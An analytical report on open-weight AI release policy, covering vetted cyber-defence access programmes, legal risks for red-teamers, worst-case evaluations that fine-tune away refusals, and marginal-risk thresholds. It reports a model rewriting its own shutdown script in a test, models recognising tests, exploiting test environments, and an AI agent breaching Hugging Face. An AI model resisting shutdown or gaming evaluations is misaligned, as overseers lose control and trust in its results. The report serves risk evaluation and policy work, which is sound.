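Vetted access could therefore allow most of the techniques that publication allows, and provide some information that publication would not. Whether it could replace publication for security testing depends on who chooses the auditors and whether they may publish unwelcome results. If developers had to admit auditors they had not chosen, the need for audits would be a weaker reason to release a dangerous model's weights. Vetted access would still exclude the many researchers who are not invited.

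### Legal protection for testers

An invited auditor works under a contract. The confidentiality clauses that Casper, Ezell and colleagues borrow from finance protect the developer but do little to protect an auditor who wants to publish.

People who test a closed service without an invitation take greater risks. Trying to make a model break its rules often breaks the terms of service too, so the developer may close the tester's account or threaten to sue. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy does not stop a company from suing or banning someone. Because the policy concerns faults in computer security, it also may not cover a researcher who persuades a chatbot to give dangerous advice without breaking into anything. Some researchers have asked developers for a "safe harbour",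 a public promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and report what they find.

A tester who runs a downloaded model on a private machine avoids most of the risks of testing a closed model, because the tester has no account to lose and no reason to enter anyone else's system. The model's licence still applies, and so do laws against producing certain material. Open weights seem to give uninvited testers a legal advantage, though companies could give users of closed models much the same protection by changing their terms.

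A tester needs the owner's permission to test someone else's live system, whichever model they use. OpenAI limits its security programme to systems that users own or have explicit authority to test. Anthropic asks companies' in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Someone using a downloaded model has the same legal duty, but nobody asks them to confirm that they have permission.

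### Programmes for vetted defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both give selected defenders access to models that they restrict for everyone else. Anthropic announced its programme in April 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), along with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. The company had found the model better than nearly all humans at identifying and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

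Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

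This selection favours organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. It leaves out most smaller ones, and in October Anthropic opened a broader scheme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

- Defense Access is for incident response, malware analysis and similar work. Individuals can apply, including volunteers who maintain open-source software.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, with up to 75 users each.
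- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to this tier.

Applicants verify their identity and describe their work. Anthropic normally keeps their data to check for misuse, and it may withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees policy violations. By default, members may only test their own organisation's systems or take part in bug bounty schemes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. A security firm needs separate approval to work for clients.

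OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Blue gives approved users general models with fewer restrictions, and Red adds models trained for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on an internal test of advanced requests, such as ways to bypass a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests under its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version available under Red, completed 95.0%.

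Blue removed the service-level filters, but the model still refused because of its training. OpenAI had to train a different version to get past those refusals, much as an outsider might do with downloaded weights, but it kept the weights and chose who could use them.

The test covers only the most aggressive kinds of request, and most defenders need help with less aggressive ones. On another of OpenAI's internal tests, which rewards finding vulnerabilities and reporting them well, the general model scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI thinks this was because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

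The terms can change quickly. In August, OpenAI said approved individuals could use either tier, Blue or Red. It now accepts individual applications only for Blue, apart from some existing exceptions, and its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. An independent researcher can therefore be approved for Blue and still get ordinary refusals from that model.

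### What the programmes have found

In May 2026, Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

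The 10,000 figure comes from Anthropic and its partners, and the update does not say how many of those findings an outside reviewer confirmed. It gives better evidence for a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. If the 62% rate held for the rest, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities.

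Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. This count came early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure, and the company thought it had missed some patches. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting because they could not keep up.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found only one entry naming Glasswing in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, according to a summary on daily.dev. The low count is weak evidence against Anthropic's figures, because the company was withholding details until users had patches, but it does mean outsiders could check very little at that stage.

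Daybreak's results are harder to total. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine to escape one of the browser's protective barriers. Google fixed the one OpenAI described in detail. OpenAI also reported more than 400 vulnerabilities in an operating system's core that could give an attacker greater control of a machine. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used an earlier model while working directly with open-source maintainers. The firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes hundreds of bugs found in the first week and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects.

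These results show that defenders can use a strong model on a large scale under controlled access. They do not show that publishing the weights would have led to fewer fixes, because nobody tested that. Either way, there would be too few people to check and repair software. Open release would have let more defenders search for flaws, but it would also have given attackers the model at the same time, leaving defenders without a head start.

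Vetting can also fail. Security Boulevard (2026) carried a report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic could close accounts on its own service, but it could not have reversed a leak of the weights.

### The case for open models in defence

Supporters of open models object to making defence depend on another company's permission. In June 2026, for example, the US order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, the successor to the Glasswing model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the security industry's frustration. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). A defender using a closed model may therefore need continuing consent from a government as well as a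 company.

Checking software with a closed model usually means sending private code to the model's provider. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention and plans to let eligible ones store the retained data on cloud systems they control, which may reduce the privacy advantage of open-weight models. A bank that does not want its code on any outside server would still prefer a model it can run itself.

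The third complaint is about refusals, and the best evidence for it is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI agent system stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing the attacker's commands and code. It then ran Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

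Hugging Face's account is direct testimony that refusals hindered a real defender and that an open-weight model solved the problem, but it is a single case. Hugging Face does not name the providers, count the refusals or say whether it had applied for vetted access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders were also facing high refusal rates across leading models.

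Vetted access might have prevented the problem if Hugging Face had arranged it in advance. Anthropic's Defense tier and Daybreak Blue both now cover incident response. Applying during an attack would be less useful, because Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and this intrusion took a weekend. Using an open-weight model also takes preparation, and Hugging Face advises defenders to have one tested and ready before they need it. Many small organisations lack the hardware and staff to do that.

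Hugging Face says that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". When it wrote this, it did not know which model the intruder had used. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026), so the incident is not evidence that open weights helped an attacker.

Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, NVIDIA and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open models and tools for defence. w.media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Hugging Face, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Palantir among the founders. NVIDIA contributed NOOA, a free framework for testing and auditing AI agents. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says the Alliance aims to give defenders more visibility and control.

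NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* compares open models with open-source software, which much of the world's infrastructure already uses. The comparison is only partly convincing, because nobody can read billions of weights and correct a mistake the way a programmer can in source code. Publishing weights therefore allows more testing without making faults easy to see or repair. The comparison works better for the Alliance's tools, which are ordinary software. Hugging Face's account is much stronger evidence about refusals during an incident than the Alliance's general case for openness.

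Running a model in house also moves responsibilities to the defender. Gartner's *Open Secure AI Alliance Highlights Trade-Offs of Open-Weight Models for CISOs* (2026) presents open-weight models as a real alternative to closed ones, but warns security chiefs of hosting problems, questions of national control and agents that act outside their instructions.

### Commercial interests

Vetted access is a product as well as a safety measure. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that vetted access lets the two companies restrict dangerous abilities and still sell them, at a time when both were considering stock market listings. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. It also offers Blue to verified government bodies at half price. These offers could help defenders who otherwise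 couldn't afford the service, and could also make them long-term customers.

The Alliance's members have their own interests. NVIDIA sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, and *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* (Patience, Montenegro and Ashley, 2026) treats the company's platform ambitions as relevant to the Alliance. Akamai, which sells computing for AI, argues in its statement on joining that defenders cannot wait for closed platforms to let them act, but OpenAI's partner page quotes an Akamai executive praising GPT-5.5 for defensive work.

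Cisco, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks helped launch both Glasswing and the Alliance, and CrowdStrike (2026) says defenders need both open models and frontier models. This suggests that large security companies, at least, see controlled access and open release as complements. They can afford both, so their choice is a poor guide for a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer.

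The table compares the three kinds of access for both activities.

| | Ordinary service access | Vetted access | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model: methods | Mostly prompts | Internal analysis, fine-tuning and training records, if the developer agrees | Internal analysis and fine-tuning |
| Who may test it | Customers, within the terms | People the developer accepts | Anyone with the hardware |
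| Repeating a result | Until the developer changes or retires the model | Same, and contracts may limit publication | Indefinitely, on a saved copy |
| Fixing a fault | Developer can update the service for everyone | Same | Developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain |
| Testing software: refusals | Common for advanced work | Fewer, depending on the tier | User can remove them |
| Private code | Goes to the provider | Goes to the provider, which usually keeps it for monitoring | Can stay in house |
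| Who can cut off access | Developer or government | Developer or government | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
| Checks on misuse | Filters, logs and bans | Identity checks, logs and bans | None by the developer on private copies |

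## Testing the most dangerous version someone could make

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can run a worst-case evaluation, in which it tries to build the most dangerous version that a capable, hostile outsider could make from those weights and measures how dangerous that version is. Few developers have reported doing this. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, the only pre-release case they knew of was OpenAI's test of gpt-oss.

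### Why testing the released model sets only a minimum

Let C(v) be the score of a version v on dangerous tasks, and let V be the set of all versions that a given attacker could make from the weights. The worst case is

W = max C(v), taken over every v in V.

The released model belongs to V, because an attacker can leave the weights unchanged. W is therefore at least as high as the released model's true score, and it can be much higher. For example, Dombrowski and colleagues found a safety gap of 0.65 for Llama 3.1 405B, and a different attack might have widened it. A worst-case evaluation also gives only a lower bound on W. If a tester builds ten modified versions, the highest score among them is a better lower bound than the released model's score, but a version the tester didn't build could score higher.

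Testers usually build a separate version of the model for each kind of harm, because one version is unlikely to be the most dangerous for all of them. A model trained hard on biology, for example, may be no better at breaking into computers. Testers also have to consider versions that people make for innocent reasons. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that fine-tuning a model for general science or cybersecurity could make it more dangerous as a by-product.

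Where a model is used matters as well as its weights. Tse and colleagues note that copies of one open-weight model may end up in healthcare, finance and unregulated personal projects, each with different oversight.

### How to build the worst version

The tester first decides who the attacker is, since a student with a rented chip can make fewer versions than a government laboratory can. Developers often leave this vague, according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each divided into tiers:

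- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as virology
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Zhang wants developers to write the profile down before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Developers then couldn't switch to a weaker attacker after seeing a bad result, and outsiders could tell whether two companies had tested for the same threat. Zhang drew the tiers from published work on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity, not from experiments, so it is still unclear whether evaluations that use them predict misuse any better.

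Testing an open-weight model against one attacker profile may not be enough, because a novice can download a version that a skilled team has retrained. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" capability threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A tester who assumes the novice also modifies the model will try little beyond jailbreaks.

After choosing which attacker to simulate, the tester removes the model's refusals. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it refused the task. The tester also checks that this has not damaged the model's general abilities.

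The tester next strengthens the dangerous skill, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. The tasks can be harmless if they need the same abilities as harmful ones. The tester then gives the model the tools a real attacker would use, such as a web browser, a command line, and software that keeps track of a long job and lets the model retry when it fails.

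The tester evaluates the modified model on tasks excluded from its training and blocks web pages that contain the answers. Finally, the tester compares the model's performance with that of human experts, closed models, and open-weight models that are already available. A fair comparison would require modifying the other open-weight models in the same way, which would multiply the cost.

### An invented example

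Suppose a developer has 200 test tasks in a dangerous field and has decided not to publish any model that completes more than 40% of them. These numbers are made up.

| Version | Tasks attempted | Tasks completed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 24 | 12 | 6% |
| Refusals removed | 200 | 62 | 31% |
| Trained further in the skill | 200 | 76 | 38% |
| Given tools and repeated attempts | 200 | 94 | 47% |

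The released model passes easily because it refuses all but the 24 mildest tasks. It still passes after the tester removes the refusals, so a developer who stopped testing there would publish it. It fails only when the tester adds both training and tools.

However, the result is close. The last score has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 200)), so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 54%.

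Suppose that an already available open-weight model scores 25% as released and 44% after the same treatment. The modified new model looks 22 points more dangerous than the existing model as released, but only 3 points more dangerous than its modified version, a difference that could be chance. Comparing a modified model with an unmodified one therefore exaggerates the danger the new release adds. Comparing two unmodified models could err in either direction, because the result partly depends on which one refuses more.

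### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI ran most of these steps on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, and the results describe the models of that year. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train an equally good model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's best reinforcement-learning methods.

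The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without hurting its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. Early tests had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they made extra training data for that skill.

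They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open-weight models |
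| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments, using unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 biologists with PhDs | Below o3, clearly above the open-weight models |

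The released model scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused every question, so anyone relying on that score would have badly misjudged what the weights could do. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. This suggests an attacker could have achieved much of it with far less than a seven-figure budget.

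Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking ability much less. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that require breaking into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, no model completed an attack in any of the five simulated computer networks. Other techniques added at most four percentage points.

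The original model never refused these hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either, because the fine-tuned model didn't use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in 4%. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would have needed 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many tries in private, but so many failures on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

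OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. The researchers also concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models without significantly advancing the frontier.

The second conclusion, that gpt-oss added little beyond rival open-weight models, is fairly well supported. The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rivals, so the comparison overstates what gpt-oss added, and the addition still looked small. The claim that the model fell short of the High threshold is less secure, because it depends on where OpenAI set that threshold and on whether the team brought out nearly everything the model could do.

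METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had addressed five of these and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology, but it did not share them.

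o3 was already close to OpenAI's High threshold in biology. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so the judgment that o3 was below the threshold may have depended heavily on that one test. OpenAI was also treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology by then.

For METR's review, OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR had to submit its account to the company for approval. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request. The review left out modifiers with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and publishes the new weights, which others could then develop further.

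The study's comparisons are now out of date, especially for hacking. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performs about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. In October, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so a set of comparison models can become outdated within a few months.

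### Testing without filters and testing without refusals

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, covered a wider range of harms when it assessed its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities.

The internal tests covered weapons and hacking, including whether the models could apply their knowledge in realistic settings. They also covered many other kinds of harmful requests, some made to models using tools. A third set paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The two models did about as well as other open-weight models on all of these tests.

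The outside organisations had access to Inkling before its release, and each took a different area:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was under test.

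Thinking Machines Lab concluded that publishing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. It also considered whether Inkling might make an existing capability easier to use, for instance because it is easy to customise. This was worth checking because two models with equal test scores can differ in how easy their capabilities are to use. The conclusion is reassuring only to the extent that existing models are safe. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding little, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

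In November 2026, Concordia AI examined what happens when DeepSeek V4 Pro runs without the provider's filters. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the payment in advance. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests or interpreting the results, and could not veto them. Concordia tested the August version of the model with and without added guardrails in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with the April version and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

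The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. This is roughly as expected, since CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had estimated that the April version was about eight months behind the frontier. Concordia found that the newer version could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

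The model's safeguards were weaker than one might expect from its modest capabilities. When testers used jailbreaks that adapted to its responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

The press paid most attention to a test in which the model could rewrite a script that would shut it down. The model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. These rates may not carry over to real use, because Concordia AI found that the model often identified this kind of test as a test. A model that identifies a situation as a test may behave better than usual or treat the shutdown as part of a game.

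Concordia's study tested the model through an API and did not alter its weights, so the results describe an unmodified copy running without the provider's filters. This is not a worst-case evaluation in the sense used here, because someone who downloads the model can also train away its refusals and strengthen its skills. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will now retest models without external guardrails before publishing weights. Those tests would miss the same modifications unless the company also fine-tunes the models.

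Concordia seems reasonably independent of DeepSeek for a commissioned study. However, it wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, a DeepSeek competitor that makes GLM 5.3. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but readers comparing the two models should know about it.

### How much testing a model needs

OpenAI could spend heavily on attacking its own model, but a university group releasing a small model could not. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), whose contributors include staff of the European Commission's AI Office and the research organisation RAND, discusses how to weigh what an evaluation would reveal against the burden of running it.

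Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, apply the idea to public weights. They argue that developers designed their current tests largely for closed models, and that these tests do not account for the additional risks of open-weight ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of their proposed approaches PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

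Some developers may have done more testing than they published. Even so, the count suggests that the industry tests open-weight models too little, and that demands for excessive testing have been rare so far.

The main difficulty with proportional testing is deciding which models need the expensive tests before running them. A cheap test of the released version is a poor guide, so it would be better to remove the refusals first. This need not cost much, since Dombrowski and colleagues did it with 51 examples. If the model without refusals is far less capable than what people can already download, further training is unlikely to change the decision. If it is close to a danger threshold, the developer has reason to run the expensive tests. Small models that score poorly would then need little further work, though the developer would still have to allow for skills that improve unusually fast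 with training.

### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

The main risk is that testers miss some of what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They had no real-world examples of previously unknown software vulnerabilities to train on, and did not try restoring the weapons-related documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their model often failed at hacking because it managed its time badly, misused tools or abandoned a promising approach too soon. Better supporting software might fix some of those faults without changing the weights.

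Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger's view that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Wallace and colleagues are more optimistic and regard low scores as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for an attack. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried. If several skilled teams with good tools all fail, the model probably lacks the skill, but a single team that fails in a few weeks may have run out of time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as necessary for worst-case assessment, but finds it still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

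A model can also become more dangerous after it is tested. The weights stay fixed after release, but attackers gain better software, cheaper computing and new training data, some of which newer models can generate. If a later test shows greater danger, the developer can only warn people. By then, attackers may have switched to newer models, which reduces the danger from the old one unless the newer models are harder to misuse.

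A model that recognises a test might hide a skill as well as behave better than usual. Training the model to succeed at the dangerous tasks probably gives some protection against hidden skills, because it rewards the model for using them. It does not help much with tests of behaviour, such as the shutdown test. Concordia checked its logs for signs that the model knew it was being tested and for unintended shortcuts. It found that the model had some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

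Even an accurate score may predict real harm poorly, because most test tasks are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. A worst-case evaluation can overstate the danger, since a model that answers written questions about laboratory work may not enable a novice to do that work. It can also understate the danger if the model helps with a step that nobody thought to test. Human uplift trials measure more directly how much people can achieve with a model's help. They are harder to run on a worst-case version, because researchers would have to give volunteers a model deliberately made dangerous.

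## Deciding whether, when and how to release

After a worst-case evaluation gives a developer a score, someone has to decide whether to publish the weights now, publish them later, sell access through a service or keep the model in-house. Developers have mostly made this decision in private. Tse and colleagues report that when they wrote their framework, nobody had explicitly defined risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

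### Why published weights may need a stricter threshold

A risk threshold is a line beyond which a developer holds a model back or adds protections. Developers usually draw it in terms of capability, but the harm a capability leads to also depends on how many people try to misuse it and how many of them the safeguards stop. Roughly,

expected harm = N × p × h

where N is the number of people who try to misuse the model, p is the share of them whom the safeguards fail to stop, and h is the average harm each of those people does, which rises with capability.

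In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people try to misuse a model. If a closed service stops 95% of them, 50 get through. Once the weights are public, anyone can strip the safeguards or download a stripped copy, so nearly all 1,000 get through. A developer that accepts the same expected harm in both cases can then allow only about a twentieth as much harm from each person who gets through, which means releasing a less capable model.

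Tse and colleagues also conclude that a closed model can have a higher threshold, because its safeguards and access restrictions reduce the risk, assuming the company governs itself well. That assumption matters a good deal, because the factor in the example falls from 20 to 2 if the closed service stops only half of its abusers. N can also rise, because nobody bans abusers of a downloaded model, or fall, because few people can run one with three trillion weights. The argument supports a stricter threshold for published weights, but not any particular number.

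### Marginal risk

Even a dangerous model may add little danger if people can already get something equally dangerous elsewhere. Marginal risk measures the difference a release makes:

M = E(harm with the release) − E(harm without it)

E stands for expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability. M can be negative, for example if defenders fix more flaws with the model than attackers exploit with it.

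Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known case for this standard in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They objected that many warnings about open models described what a model could do without asking whether a search engine or an older tool could do the same. They proposed that anyone claiming a risk should work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
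2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add to this.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that most had skipped some of them. They concluded that in many areas the research was too thin to show how much risk open models added. The models of early 2024 were far weaker than today's, so that finding may no longer hold, but the method does not depend on it. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

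The result depends heavily on what counts as already available. If a closed model can write a working attack but its developer blocks most people who ask for one, an open-weight model with the same skill may greatly expand what attackers can do, even though it adds nothing to what AI can do. Since M is about harm, the baseline should be what attackers can get in practice, including from closed services whose safeguards fail. Thinking Machines Lab compared Inkling with existing open-weight models, which is usually more demanding than a comparison with closed models because the best closed models are more capable.

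### How small permitted steps add up

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Let H₀ be the expected harm today and Hₖ the expected harm after the k-th release. If every developer follows the rule Hₖ − Hₖ₋₁ ≤ ε, where ε is some small amount, the total increase after n releases, Hₙ − H₀, can be as large as nε, which grows without limit as n increases.

The table shows an invented series of ten models that several developers publish over twenty months. Each developer tests the most dangerous version of its model that it can make, and publishes the model's weights if that version scores no more than 3 percentage points above the best existing open-weight model modified in the same way.

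| Release | Previous best | New model | Increase (points) | Total increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 23% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 23% | 26% | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 26% | 28% | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 28% | 31% | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 31% | 34% | 3 | 14 |
| 6 | 34% | 37% | 3 | 17 |
| 7 | 37% | 39% | 2 | 19 |
| 8 | 39% | 42% | 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 42% | 45% | 3 | 25 |
| 10 | 45% | 48% | 3 | 28 |

Every release passes, and the share of dangerous tasks that the best open-weight model completes rises from a fifth to nearly half. A fixed ceiling of 40% would have stopped the eighth release.

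Ordinary tests would not detect steps this small. With 200 tasks per model and scores around 30%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 9 points, so each developer could honestly report no significant difference from the previous model. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,800 tasks per model, or somewhat fewer if developers compared the models task by task.

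Someone defending the marginal standard can reply that the tenth developer is not responsible for the other nine. By holding back, it would prevent an increase of 3 points, not 28, so the standard correctly describes what one decision changes. That seems right to me for a single decision, but a rule for a whole industry governs all ten, and one company may make several of them.

One remedy is to freeze the baseline by comparing each model with the best open-weight model of a fixed date. With a baseline of 20% and a total allowance of 12 points, the series would have ended after the fourth release. But a frozen baseline eventually blocks models that add nothing to what people can already download. Tse and colleagues prefer periodic reviews, in which developers check whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Reviews are more flexible, but they only help if someone acts on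 the findings.

Harm also need not rise in proportion to the score. It could jump when models can first carry out a whole attack without expert help, or stay flat if defenders improve as fast as the models do. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison, and must base that limit on a judgment about how well society can cope.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues try to supply such a view in their framework of November 2026. It covers only models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier, and it asks developers to weigh four things together:

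- Deployment environment is where and under what oversight people will use the model. Published weights may end up anywhere.
- Threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do to make a harmful scenario possible. For open weights, this means what the worst-case version can do.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through better network security or checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

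The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can safely absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year if defences improve. Tse and colleagues also point out that open models can strengthen resilience by giving defenders better tools.

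The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for maliciously modified versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protections by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, restrict access, or offer a service while evaluating the weights |
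| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an unacceptable outcome in a particular field | Suspend or postpone release and re-evaluate |

If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues say the response must come from the wider ecosystem, including hosting platforms and defenders.

How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified tests. Developers should also test again after a material change in the model's training data, training method, tools or form of release. A company that has tested a model only as a service would therefore have to test it again before publishing its weights.

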